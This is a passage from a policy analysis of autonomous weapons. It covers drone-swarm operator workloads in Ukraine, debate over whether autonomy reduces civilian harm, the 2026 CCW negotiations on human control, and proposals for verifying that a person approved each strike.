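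Norway replied that the wording did not demand constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway read it to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. A ship's captain who has checked the airspace and switched on the gun has made the necessary judgement, and may have nothing to reconsider in the next five seconds. An officer whose drones search a road for an hour will probably have something to reconsider during that time. Norway said this is why a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always.

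Norway's answer seems right. Singapore's objection to making a person approve every shot at a missile is conclusive, but the wording it criticised didn't require that. The dispute in Geneva was about whether people must be able to change their minds while there is still time.

The problem with slow drones is their number. A single Shahed leaves an operator minutes to decide, but if 100 arrive together and the operator spends 15 seconds on each, the operator can approve at most 26 interceptions in 400 seconds. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* calls this the arithmetic of mass attack, in which the attacker can send more drones than any manually operated defence can handle. Stopping them with missiles is expensive, since a Patriot interceptor costs over $3 million and a Shahed as little as $35,000, according to Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in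 Ukraine's favor* (2026).

Interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine says more than 60% of their missions succeed. At a 60% success rate, even the $5,000 drones cost about $8,300 for each drone destroyed. Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited interceptor drones with over 70% of the Shaheds brought down over Kyiv in February 2026.

So far Ukraine has automated the flying of its interceptors but left the choice of target to people. In the system described in *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, software handles 95% of the interception cycle, but an operator picks the enemy drone and orders the attack. The British-Ukrainian Octopus interceptor guides itself in the final phase, and RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* says this makes a hit significantly more likely. So a defence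 against slow drones can be effective even if a person approves each attack, as long as there are enough operators. People may not keep this role, since Small Wars Journal described a 64-interceptor battery under construction that would need them only at the last step, and even there only "for now".

### One operator and a large swarm

Engineers who study robot teams have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can supervise:

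Number of machines = 1 + (time each can work alone ÷ time each request takes)

If a drone searches alone for five minutes between requests, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each target it finds, one person can handle 1 + (300 ÷ 30) = 11 drones. A swarm of 1,000 would need 91 operators. This is optimistic, because the formula assumes that requests arrive evenly. If 11 drones reach an enemy column together and all send requests at once, their operator won't get to the last target for five minutes, and by then the column may have gone.

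The drones also have to send a picture with each request. That uses radio capacity, can reveal where they are, and gives the enemy a signal to jam. While the drones wait, they drain their batteries and are easier to hit.

The main difficulty in making every attack wait for a person comes when hundreds of drones need an answer in the same minute. The total amount of work is more manageable. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn expect Ukraine to produce five to six million drones and other robotic systems in 2026. Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from a request to a strike. If five million drones each took 15 minutes of one person's time, that would be 1.25 million hours, or a year's work for about 625 people. Real crews are larger and spend much of their time waiting, so the true number would be many times higher, but a country at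 war could still find enough people.

A military can reduce that peak by having people approve each target rather than each drone's attack. If 20 drones attack five tanks, an operator makes five approvals instead of 20, and the software can decide which drone hits which tank and send another if one is shot down. This would not help a swarm hunting hundreds of scattered vehicles. It is also not yet clear how much militaries would lose by waiting for a person, because CSIS found that Ukraine had carried out only small experiments and had not fielded true swarms.

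### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Some supporters of autonomy argue that making a person approve every strike could lead to civilian deaths as well as military ones. Software might see better than a tired operator, and Arkin thinks a machine could risk holding fire because it has no life to protect.

The argument about sensors doesn't require removing the person from the decision, because an operator can use the same thermal camera and recognition software. The software could also be allowed to stop a strike but not to start one. For example, a drone that had lost contact with its operator could break off its attack if it recognised a bus, even though a person had chosen the target. This would capture much of the benefit, unless people wrongly rejected so many targets that commanders turned to cruder weapons such as artillery.

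Today's recognition software also makes mistakes that people catch. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, says in CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to double-check its target locks. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error by a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could endanger civilians or the drone's own side.

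High hit rates are weak evidence of fewer civilian deaths. Suppose an army wants to hit 15 targets. It needs 100 drones at a 15% hit rate but only 20 at 75%, so it launches 80 fewer armed drones and bystanders are safer from crashes and misses. But if one in fifty of the chosen targets is a civilian car mistaken for a military one, a better-guided drone is more likely to hit it. The number of civilians killed by mistaken identity for each military target destroyed stays the same unless identification improves too.

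Remotely piloted drones offer a partial test of the argument about fear, because their pilots are already out of danger. In 2013 the American analyst Larry Lewis, who had studied classified military data, reported that a drone strike in Afghanistan was about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a manned aircraft. The missions and the crews' training differed, so this doesn't show that safety made pilots careless. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators had followed a car for about eight hours. The operators were safe, but they feared for the troops at the airport, where a suicide bomber had struck three days earlier.

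Those were human mistakes, and better software might have prevented some of them, but they show that removing the danger to the attacker isn't enough. The small drones that armies now buy by the million also can't wait as Arkin's robot can. Jajcay notes that his team's attack drones could not really hover or linger over a target, and most such drones are single-use. As the battery runs down, the choice is often to attack now or waste the drone.

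A fair test of the claim that autonomy would save civilians would compare autonomous and human-approved strikes on similar targets in similar places, and count civilian deaths for each military target destroyed. The Ukrainian hit rates can't settle this, because they show how often drones reached their targets but not who was there. The claim is plausible for some weapons, such as one that attacks only warships on the open sea, but the hit rates don't support it for drones that hunt vehicles on roads.

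### Four narrower rules

Governments and humanitarian groups have several ways to keep some human control without requiring a person to approve every target.

| Rule | Military advantage that survives | Route to catastrophe that stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve every target except incoming munitions | Missile and drone defence, and terminal guidance | Escalation, if a defence misidentifies an aircraft |
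| Allow autonomy only against things that are military by nature | Also attacks on tanks, radars and warships out of radio contact | Escalation between armed forces, including attacks on nuclear forces |
| Ban only anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Also autonomous attacks on supply vehicles of any kind | Escalation, and mass attacks on civilian traffic |
| Approve each attack, within tight limits | Most short attacks, including those by small swarms | A deliberate massacre made up of many small attacks |

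Exempting weapons that shoot down incoming munitions would give up the least human control. Shooting down a missile usually kills nobody, so the other side has less reason to retaliate than it would after a strike on a crewed ship. But the Patriot crew that killed two airmen in 2003 believed they were shooting at a munition, so an exemption would have to depend on where a defence operates and what else is in the air, as well as on its intended target. Interceptor drones are also a risk because someone could reprogramme many of them to attack cars. Ukraine made 100,000 in a year, and a stockpile that large could be used for a massacre.

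Limiting autonomy to targets that are military by nature would protect many civilians but give up some military advantage. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon looking for buses couldn't tell which it was carrying. Vans present the same problem, and Axe's article shows a Hornet about to hit a Russian one. An army lorry is military by nature, but a borrowed delivery van is a lawful target only because of how the army is using it. Under this limit, Ukraine would need a person to check the targets in part of its campaign against supply vehicles.

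This rule has a serious gap as a safeguard against nuclear war. Missile launchers, early-warning radars and submarines are all military by nature, so the rule would allow autonomous weapons to attack them, even though losing them might lead a government to use its nuclear weapons. States could close the gap by requiring a person to approve each attack on nuclear forces or their warning systems, which would hinder few military operations.

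A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be the most direct way to prevent the massacre that Russell and Aguirre fear, if it stopped states from building large stocks of drones that recognise people. Armies would seem to lose little at short range, because a pilot could still choose a soldier on the screen and let terminal guidance finish the attack. They would lose more beyond radio contact, where weapons could no longer hunt infantry. The line between targeting people and targeting vehicles would also cause disputes. Volkov says Russian troops now commonly travel on motorcycles and quad bikes, and the pilot quoted in Hunder's article said his guidance system was trained to recognise motorcycles. A moving motorcycle has a rider, so a weapon that targets one is attacking a person. The ban would need to cover such weapons, or armies could still autonomously kill people who were riding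 vehicles.

Requiring a person to approve each attack, rather than each target, keeps the most military value, though how much depends on how tight the limits are. A commander could still send Hornets for half an hour, with a maximum of ten strikes, to a road that recent surveillance shows only the army is using. But the commander could not order an open-ended hunt across a province. The rule mainly protects against mistakes, because a government that wanted to commit a massacre could approve a thousand such attacks.

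Waiting for a person could also slow an accidental war. Norway wanted the text to mention limits on how many engagements a system can carry out before someone has to reauthorise it. Suppose two rival swarms each had to stop after destroying five of the other's drones. After a false alarm, at most ten drones would be destroyed before people on both sides had to decide whether to continue. But if only one side kept to the limit, its drones would wait for permission while the other side's kept shooting.

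## What have governments agreed on human control?

Governments have looked for common rules because a limit on how many targets a swarm can attack does little to prevent an accidental war if only one side keeps to it. They have agreed, in a text that is not legally binding, that people need to exercise control and judgement when using autonomous weapons. They haven't agreed that this requires anything beyond existing law.

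According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties decided in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on the subject, and the talks began the next year. A formal group of experts took over in 2017 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The word "instrument" was deliberately vague and could mean a treaty or a political declaration. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. It adopted the elements on the night of 4 September 2026, after stopping the clock to finish within its mandate.

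### From the December draft to the September text

The group worked from a "rolling text" that In den Bosch revised during the talks. The version of 18 December 2025, by the CCW GGE on LAWS, recorded wording on which the group had provisionally reached consensus. More drafts followed in June, July and September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The right-hand column below therefore relies on descriptions of it by the chair, governments and Human Rights Watch.

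| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Elements of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening | Much the same, with an agreed reading that capability counts and the designer's purpose doesn't |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| The law that applies | International law, "in particular" the law of war | International law applicable in armed conflict |
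| Uncontrollable effects | Use prohibited if effects can't be anticipated and limited | No such prohibition, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture and stockpiling | States "shall refrain" from both if the weapon can't be used lawfully | Paragraph removed |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at both stages | References removed |

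The paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling was probably the biggest loss for preventing a catastrophe, because limits on use alone won't stop a government that intends a massacre. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and he suggested that the paragraph could return in future negotiations.

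Even that paragraph would have been a weak barrier, because it covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully. A government could argue that drones that recognise people can be used lawfully against soldiers in an empty desert, and then stockpile a million of them.

The law of war already addresses Brazil's complaint about uncontrollable effects in another form, by prohibiting indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. But a specific rule would have helped a military lawyer who wanted to stop an open-ended search of a populated district. Without one, the lawyer has to argue from general principles that the commander may interpret differently. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text does restrict systems that can't comply with the law of war.

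Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Roughly, a weapon is predictable if users know what it will do, reliable if it does so consistently, explainable if someone can say why it chose a target, and traceable if investigators can reconstruct what happened. None of the four words appears in the December draft, so they must have been added later. Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability in the draft of 3 September, which suggests that the reference to reliability was removed in the last two days of talks.

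A week after the adoption, In den Bosch told a committee preparing the review conference that the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. This requirement achieves part of what predictability was meant to achieve, but it does much less for traceability, because a commander can understand a weapon well without keeping any record of why it struck a particular truck.

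One loss seems smaller than reported. Human Rights Watch says the text now refers only to the law of war instead of all international law, but the chair and Brazil both describe the wording as international law applicable in armed conflict, which is broader. The United States had proposed that phrase as a compromise, and Norway read it as including human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

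Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Why the word order mattered

Delegates spent much of the last session on the difference between "human judgement and control" and "control and human judgment", according to the United Nations transcript of one afternoon's debate. The word "human" naturally applies to both nouns in the first phrase, but only to "judgment" in the second.

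Israel wanted the new order because it thought the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, judgement before launch could be enough. The United Kingdom's reason was that it sees control as a large set of arrangements through which a state governs its armed forces and their equipment, with direct human control only one of them. In its view, the essential human role is to judge what the law requires, and the other arrangements then put that judgement into effect.

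Pakistan objected that control is as human as judgement, because people set a weapon's area, time limit and target profile. If the text called only judgement human, someone could read it as allowing a machine to control itself. Norway, also sceptical, said that even "human judgment and control" had been a major concession, and that the people who make legal judgements must be able to apply the results to the weapon.

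The final text seems to address Pakistan's main worry. After it was adopted, France said the text reaffirmed that humans exercise control over autonomous systems, and Italy added that they may do so directly or indirectly. A government would therefore struggle to claim that a weapon's own software satisfies the requirement. But "indirectly" could cover very different practices, and the more important argument was about what it should mean.

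During the debate, the draft said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly "provided they determine" that the anticipated effects of the attack would be lawful. Israel thought this demanded too much, because it could require a person to make a determination for each use. Pakistan and Norway thought it might demand too little. A commander could make the determination in good faith, launch the weapon and have no further duty, even if the situation changed. They preferred an Irish proposal under which people must also keep the capacity to put their judgement into effect. (Singapore's objection about air defence was to this proposal.)

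Pakistan distinguished between care and capacity. Suppose a commander studies a district thoroughly, concludes that only the enemy is using its roads, and launches drones that nobody can recall. Refugees arrive an hour later. The commander acted with care but cannot stop the attack. The commander has complied if control means care, "whatever the system was capable of doing" (Pakistan's words, according to the transcript), but not if it means capacity.

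On 3 September, in den Bosch revised these paragraphs to balance the two sides, and delegations discussed them informally that night. The United States later called the result a critical advance in collective thinking. Mexico regretted that the text did not define human judgement and control more clearly.

### What Turkey put on record

According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey told the group shortly before the adoption how it understood the text, and asked for its statement to appear on the convention's official website. It rejected any need for constant, direct human control and made several other points that show how little the agreement would require of a reluctant government.

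- The elements create no new legal obligations.
- Where the text uses "must", it reflects duties a state already has, and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I and did not accept that these passages reflect customary law.
- The paragraph on changes to a mission's parameters still allows a weapon to act by itself within limits a person has authorised, including to protect itself.
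- Nobody should have to share source code or training data.
- The group's work should be neither a step towards a binding treaty nor the basis for one.

Turkey's statement doesn't bind other governments. But no delegation had to accept the opposite view to join the consensus, and Israel had argued for much the same reading of control. France had reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. Governments that disagree about whether a person must be able to stop an attack could therefore all accept the text.

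### What the different sides want

Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It called human control important but said each state should choose its own methods. It wanted the group of experts to remain a place for discussion. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. It described the measures in the draft as examples of useful tools, and said that control and judgement are not a separate legal rule.

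The United States opposes a binding agreement, but it made detailed proposals for the group's further work. It wanted a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical problems. It also suggested that governments voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. These proposals could lead to better rules, because the group left difficult questions unresolved, including when a state must review a weapon again after modifying it. They could also prolong the talks for years while states deploy the weapons.

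In a short statement to the committee, China supported continued development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not mention a binding treaty. India wanted more time for structured deliberation and for governments to share how they apply the agreed elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology and against creating parallel sets of rules in other forums.

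Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Africa and Cuba wanted a mandate to negotiate. Mexico argued that the remaining disagreements showed governments had identified the issues clearly enough to negotiate over them. Switzerland also wanted negotiations on a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France said it could support negotiations but would work towards whatever mandate could win consensus. Singapore agreed that a binding treaty would be the gold standard, but said a premature one would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed out.

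The ICRC accepts less than direct control of a weapon because it thinks the law requires people to control the weapon's effects. But it wants firmer limits than the elements provide. ICRC (2026) urged governments to treat the July draft as a baseline and not to narrow the draft's definition. In a summary, the ICRC repeats its proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to objectives that are military by nature. The December draft had come close to the second proposal by restricting use to "military objects". Read literally, this wording would also have ruled out targeting infantry.

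Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). It joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch in asking the review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

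### How many states want a treaty?

Reports from late 2026 give three very different numbers for the support behind new rules, because they count support for different things.

| States | What they supported | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 76 | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch, September |
| Over 100 | A new international treaty | The Guardian, November |
| 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument | The ICRC, November |

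The clearest commitment comes from the states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text from the Group of Governmental Experts. Their number has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states backed a joint statement, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes as a highlight of the group's session. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 willing states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. A month later there were 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 make up about 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, so they could win a vote if the CCW held one.

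The second number is vaguer, because a state can favour a treaty in principle without having told the CCW that it is ready to negotiate on this text. The number comes from The Guardian, as reported by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which adds that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol. Ukraine's position is notable because the country is at war and its Hornet drones may already choose their own targets.

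The largest number of states, 163, supported a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2026, according to the ICRC statement in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). The committee deals with disarmament and includes all UN members. The ICRC says the resolution calls on states to negotiate "an instrument", so a government could vote for it and still oppose a binding treaty.

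Earlier resolutions had similar support. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. These votes show broad and lasting concern, but they don't commit any state to particular limits, and resolutions of this kind aren't binding on the states that vote for them.

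### What the review conference decided

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The group of experts had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which relays the Associated Press.

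Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said delegates agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Other accounts give the word as "elaborate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument, and may recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Thöni said the experts would clarify which weapons the law of war allows states to prohibit and which states can only regulate.

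This goes further than the previous mandate, which asked only for elements, because an instrument is a finished document. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to A News. But Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026, and the parties have now postponed even the decision on whether to have one. The result could be a political declaration that repeats the September elements.

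LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules. Procedural disputes kept the conference from reviewing how well states were implementing the convention's existing rules, which Nakamitsu said disappointed her. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

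### Consensus, or a treaty somewhere else

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any party formally objects. A single party could therefore block the negotiations that 70 parties wanted. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

Consensus helps by keeping the countries that build these weapons in the talks and giving them a reason to take the outcome seriously. For example, Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel all develop or use autonomous weapons, and they now share the September definition of such a weapon. That makes it harder to escape a future rule by claiming that a drone was designed for something else.

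Each CCW protocol binds only the states that separately consent to it. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons go through and avoid being bound by it by refusing to join. By blocking the protocol, Russia prevents other states from adopting stricter rules for themselves within the convention.

Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties have a conference convened to consider a new protocol. All states must be invited. The 70 parties would be enough if they acted together. But the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority probably couldn't adopt one without consensus.

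The other option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as states have done before when it produced less than they wanted. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines without banning anti-personnel mines, and the next year a group of governments led by Canada concluded a ban outside the UN. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly can also set up negotiations by a vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these three treaties.

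A separate treaty could also cover more situations. The CCW deals with armed conflict, so a protocol to it would not necessarily restrict police or border guards. The CCW also covers only conventional weapons, which is one reason governments have made their promises about nuclear command elsewhere.

Many governments that want binding rules would prefer to negotiate them in Geneva. South Africa warned the preparatory committee against moving the talks, because competing forums could deepen divisions. South Korea made a similar argument. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the goal could not be "indefinitely postponed". Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate, and proposed limiting its meetings to five days if it continued as before.

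The better forum depends partly on the danger. An accidental war between automated forces is most likely to involve major military powers, so a treaty without them would do little to prevent one. A treaty among willing states could do more about the spread of small drones that hunt people, because it could stop its members from making or selling them. It would have less effect if armed groups could buy the same drones from a country that hadn't joined. The 70 parties could begin negotiating elsewhere without Russia's consent if the experts are still deadlocked in 2028, or they could do so now.

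## Can anyone check that a person made the decision?

Governments negotiating a rule on human control will want to know whether their rivals are obeying it. Human control is much harder to check than the number of tanks or missiles, because it may depend on a few lines of software. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera, radio and explosive, and differ only in whether the program waits for an operator's approval before the drone attacks. An engineer could remove that step, copy the new program onto every drone in a depot, and restore the old one before inspectors arrived.

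The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) partly agrees. He thinks it is practically impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon can't attack by itself, but he argues that states could check afterwards whether a person controlled an attack.

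### Capability, configuration and past attacks

The commission and Altmann can both be right, because an outsider might want to verify any of three things.

- Capability: could this weapon select and attack a target without a person's approval?
- Configuration: is it currently set up so that it can't attack until someone approves?
- A past attack: did a person approve this particular strike?

The Patriot missile system can always fire by itself, but whether it does depends on its mode. In April 2003, even the American officer whose order led to the loss of an F-18 may not have known which mode the batteries were in. A foreign inspector who had visited a week earlier would have known no more than the officer did.

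The elements of September 2026 define an autonomous weapon by its capability. Capability is the hardest of the three to check, because any drone with a camera and a decent processor may need only a software update to acquire it. Past attacks are easier to check, but doing so comes too late to save the people they killed.

### The drone in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country, described a 2020 offensive in which forces of the Turkish-backed government pushed back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without needing a data connection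 to an operator. News outlets reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

The panel did not state that an autonomous drone had killed anyone, and the "or" in its account leaves open which kind of drone attacked whom. The remains of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, but it was unclear who had deployed the drones, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. The Verge took the panel's later reference to "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, in an analysis reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, but in the panel's text the phrase refers to his anti-aircraft systems. The government's forces were also using howitzers and rockets, which made it harder to link any death to one weapon.

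Even the drone's capability is disputed. Its manufacturer, STM, had advertised onboard machine learning that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the UN report appeared, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The UN panel said how the drone was programmed but didn't explain in that passage how it knew. Nobody has publicly established whether an operator chose the target in any particular attack.

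Kallenborn, the drone swarm analyst, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the drone could be used autonomously but said we don't necessarily know if it was. The panel had a Security Council mandate and confidential sources, so journalists and rival governments would probably do no better with a similar case.

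### Looking inside the weapon

Inspectors could check by reading the weapon's software, but sceptics object that this would expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit, and that the owner could change the program as soon as the inspectors left. The second objection is stronger, because a state can update thousands of drones in an afternoon, while building enough missiles to exceed a limit takes years.

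Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, tries to make inspection less intrusive by opening only part of the weapon.

1. The owner keeps the operating system, navigation and other sensitive parts closed. Inspectors assume that these parts contain AI.
2. The owner opens the part that fires the weapon.
3. Every command to that part has to pass through a short checkpoint program, which inspectors can read.
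4. Inspectors confirm that the checkpoint accepts an order to fire only from the operator, and not from any of the closed parts.

The checkpoint could let software suggest coordinates but block it from giving the order to fire. To check for human approval, inspectors would need to know only that the neural network can't set off the weapon, not how it recognises a tank. This matters because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, methods for interpreting neural networks can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept, whereas nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements.

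Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way. His method suits a large drone that releases missiles better than one that attacks by crashing, because the crashing drone's steering is part of the weapon. On a crashing drone, the checkpoint would have to control the fuse, so that in an unapproved attack a few kilograms of plastic would still hit the target but the charge would not explode.

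To detect later changes, an inspector could store a digital fingerprint of the approved program, and a device on the weapon could periodically recalculate the fingerprint and transmit it for comparison. Another device could monitor the faint radiation that the processor gives off for signs that it was running a different program. Both devices would have to survive on a battlefield, and a military might not want its drones to carry a transmitter that sends data to foreign inspectors.

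Inspectors could also look for specialised AI chips, which would reveal less than the code. But Mittelsteadt concedes that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip would also prove little, because a drone whose operator chooses every target may carry one for terminal guidance.

Cryptography may eventually let a state prove which program produced a result without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which it took 803 seconds to produce such a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. The models on drones are much smaller, and a state could produce the proof after the attack. But the proof would cover only the computation that the owner submitted for checking.

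Governments may refuse all of this. Turkey rejected any duty to share source code in its September 2026 statement, according to the United Nations transcript. The elements included no such duty, so Turkey was guarding against a future demand. Other arms exporters would probably take the same view, so a method that doesn't require them to share source code has a better chance of acceptance.

### Sealing the evidence of an attack

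Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to check that a person made the decision. They wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban. Under their treaty, a person would have to select each target and order each attack, except in some last-second defences against incoming projectiles. An international organisation would check compliance roughly as follows.

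1. **Record.** The control station saves what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each carry a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon won't work without the keys. The weapon separately records when it fired.
2. **Seal.** A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash, which acts as a fingerprint. A "glass box", so called because outsiders know exactly how it works, stores the hash with the time of the order.
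3. **Link.** The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This shows that the two were in contact, and the order must have come before the shot.
4. **Deposit.** Inspectors collect the hashes on regular visits, or download them over a secure connection. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. **Disclose.** Months later, the organisation asks for the record of a particular attack, either because someone has challenged it or because its number came up in a random draw. It calculates the hash again and compares the result with the one it holds.

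A hash is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common method turns the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different 64. The state therefore commits itself to one version of events without revealing it. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, proposed using such commitments in arms control in 1990, so that NATO and the Soviet Union could declare where their conventional forces were, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

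**Forged inputs.** The hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the computer sealed it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A state could leave the keys plugged in, let software issue the orders, and add a video of somebody's hands. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is hard to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

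The scheme does make cheating more work. A government can't wait for an accusation and then invent an operator, because it has already deposited the hash. It would have to forge a convincing record at the time of every unapproved attack, without knowing which records the organisation would later ask to see.

Random checks need surprisingly few records. If a share *p* of all attacks went ahead without approval, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is:

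Chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the attacks were unapproved (*p* = 1%), a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the military carried out a hundred thousand attacks or five million. The auditors would still have to recognise that its record was forged. If only 0.2% were unapproved, the chance would fall to 45%. But 0.2% of five million is 10,000 attacks, and that many in one city would raise suspicion even without a random sample.

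**Missing records.** A drone that the state never registered has no glass box and deposits no hash, so the organisation would learn of it only from wreckage, a witness or footage of a strike that matched nothing in its files. A state could also claim that the enemy had blown up the control station before anyone copied the records. Some of those claims would be true, but they would be harder to believe if the missing records were mostly from attacks that other states had challenged.

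One-way drones are harder to check because the second glass box explodes with the weapon. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it hits, and that the station calculate both hashes. All the evidence would then come from the control station, and a jammer may block the drone's last message. Most of the drones in Ukraine are one-way, and Altmann says the rules for them still need to be worked out. He expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the weapon's. That is plausible for a large armed drone, but less so for a small one whose whole guidance module costs $50 to $100.

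The times stored with the deposited hashes would show a thief how many attacks a military had carried out and when, although the hashes themselves would be gibberish, as Gubrud and Altmann say. An enemy would find those times useful during a war, so a state might insist on making the deposits late or with a neutral country. Disclosing the records would reveal more, including what the cameras can see and how crews work, and could incriminate the crew. Altmann would delay disclosure until the information no longer affects the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much longer than a year.

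The record might show an operator approving forty targets in ten minutes. It couldn't show whether the operator had thought about any of them, but the time spent on each and the picture on the screen would be far better evidence of this than anyone has for the reviews in Gaza. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to be able to tell fighters from civilians in those pictures without relying on the machine's assessment, and otherwise to hold fire.

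The scheme answers the sceptics' point about updates, because what the software could do doesn't matter if a person can be shown to have given the order. It works best for a government that wants to prove its innocence or discipline its own forces. It would do little to stop a massacre or an accidental war, because the audit might come a year later.

### Locks that need a key

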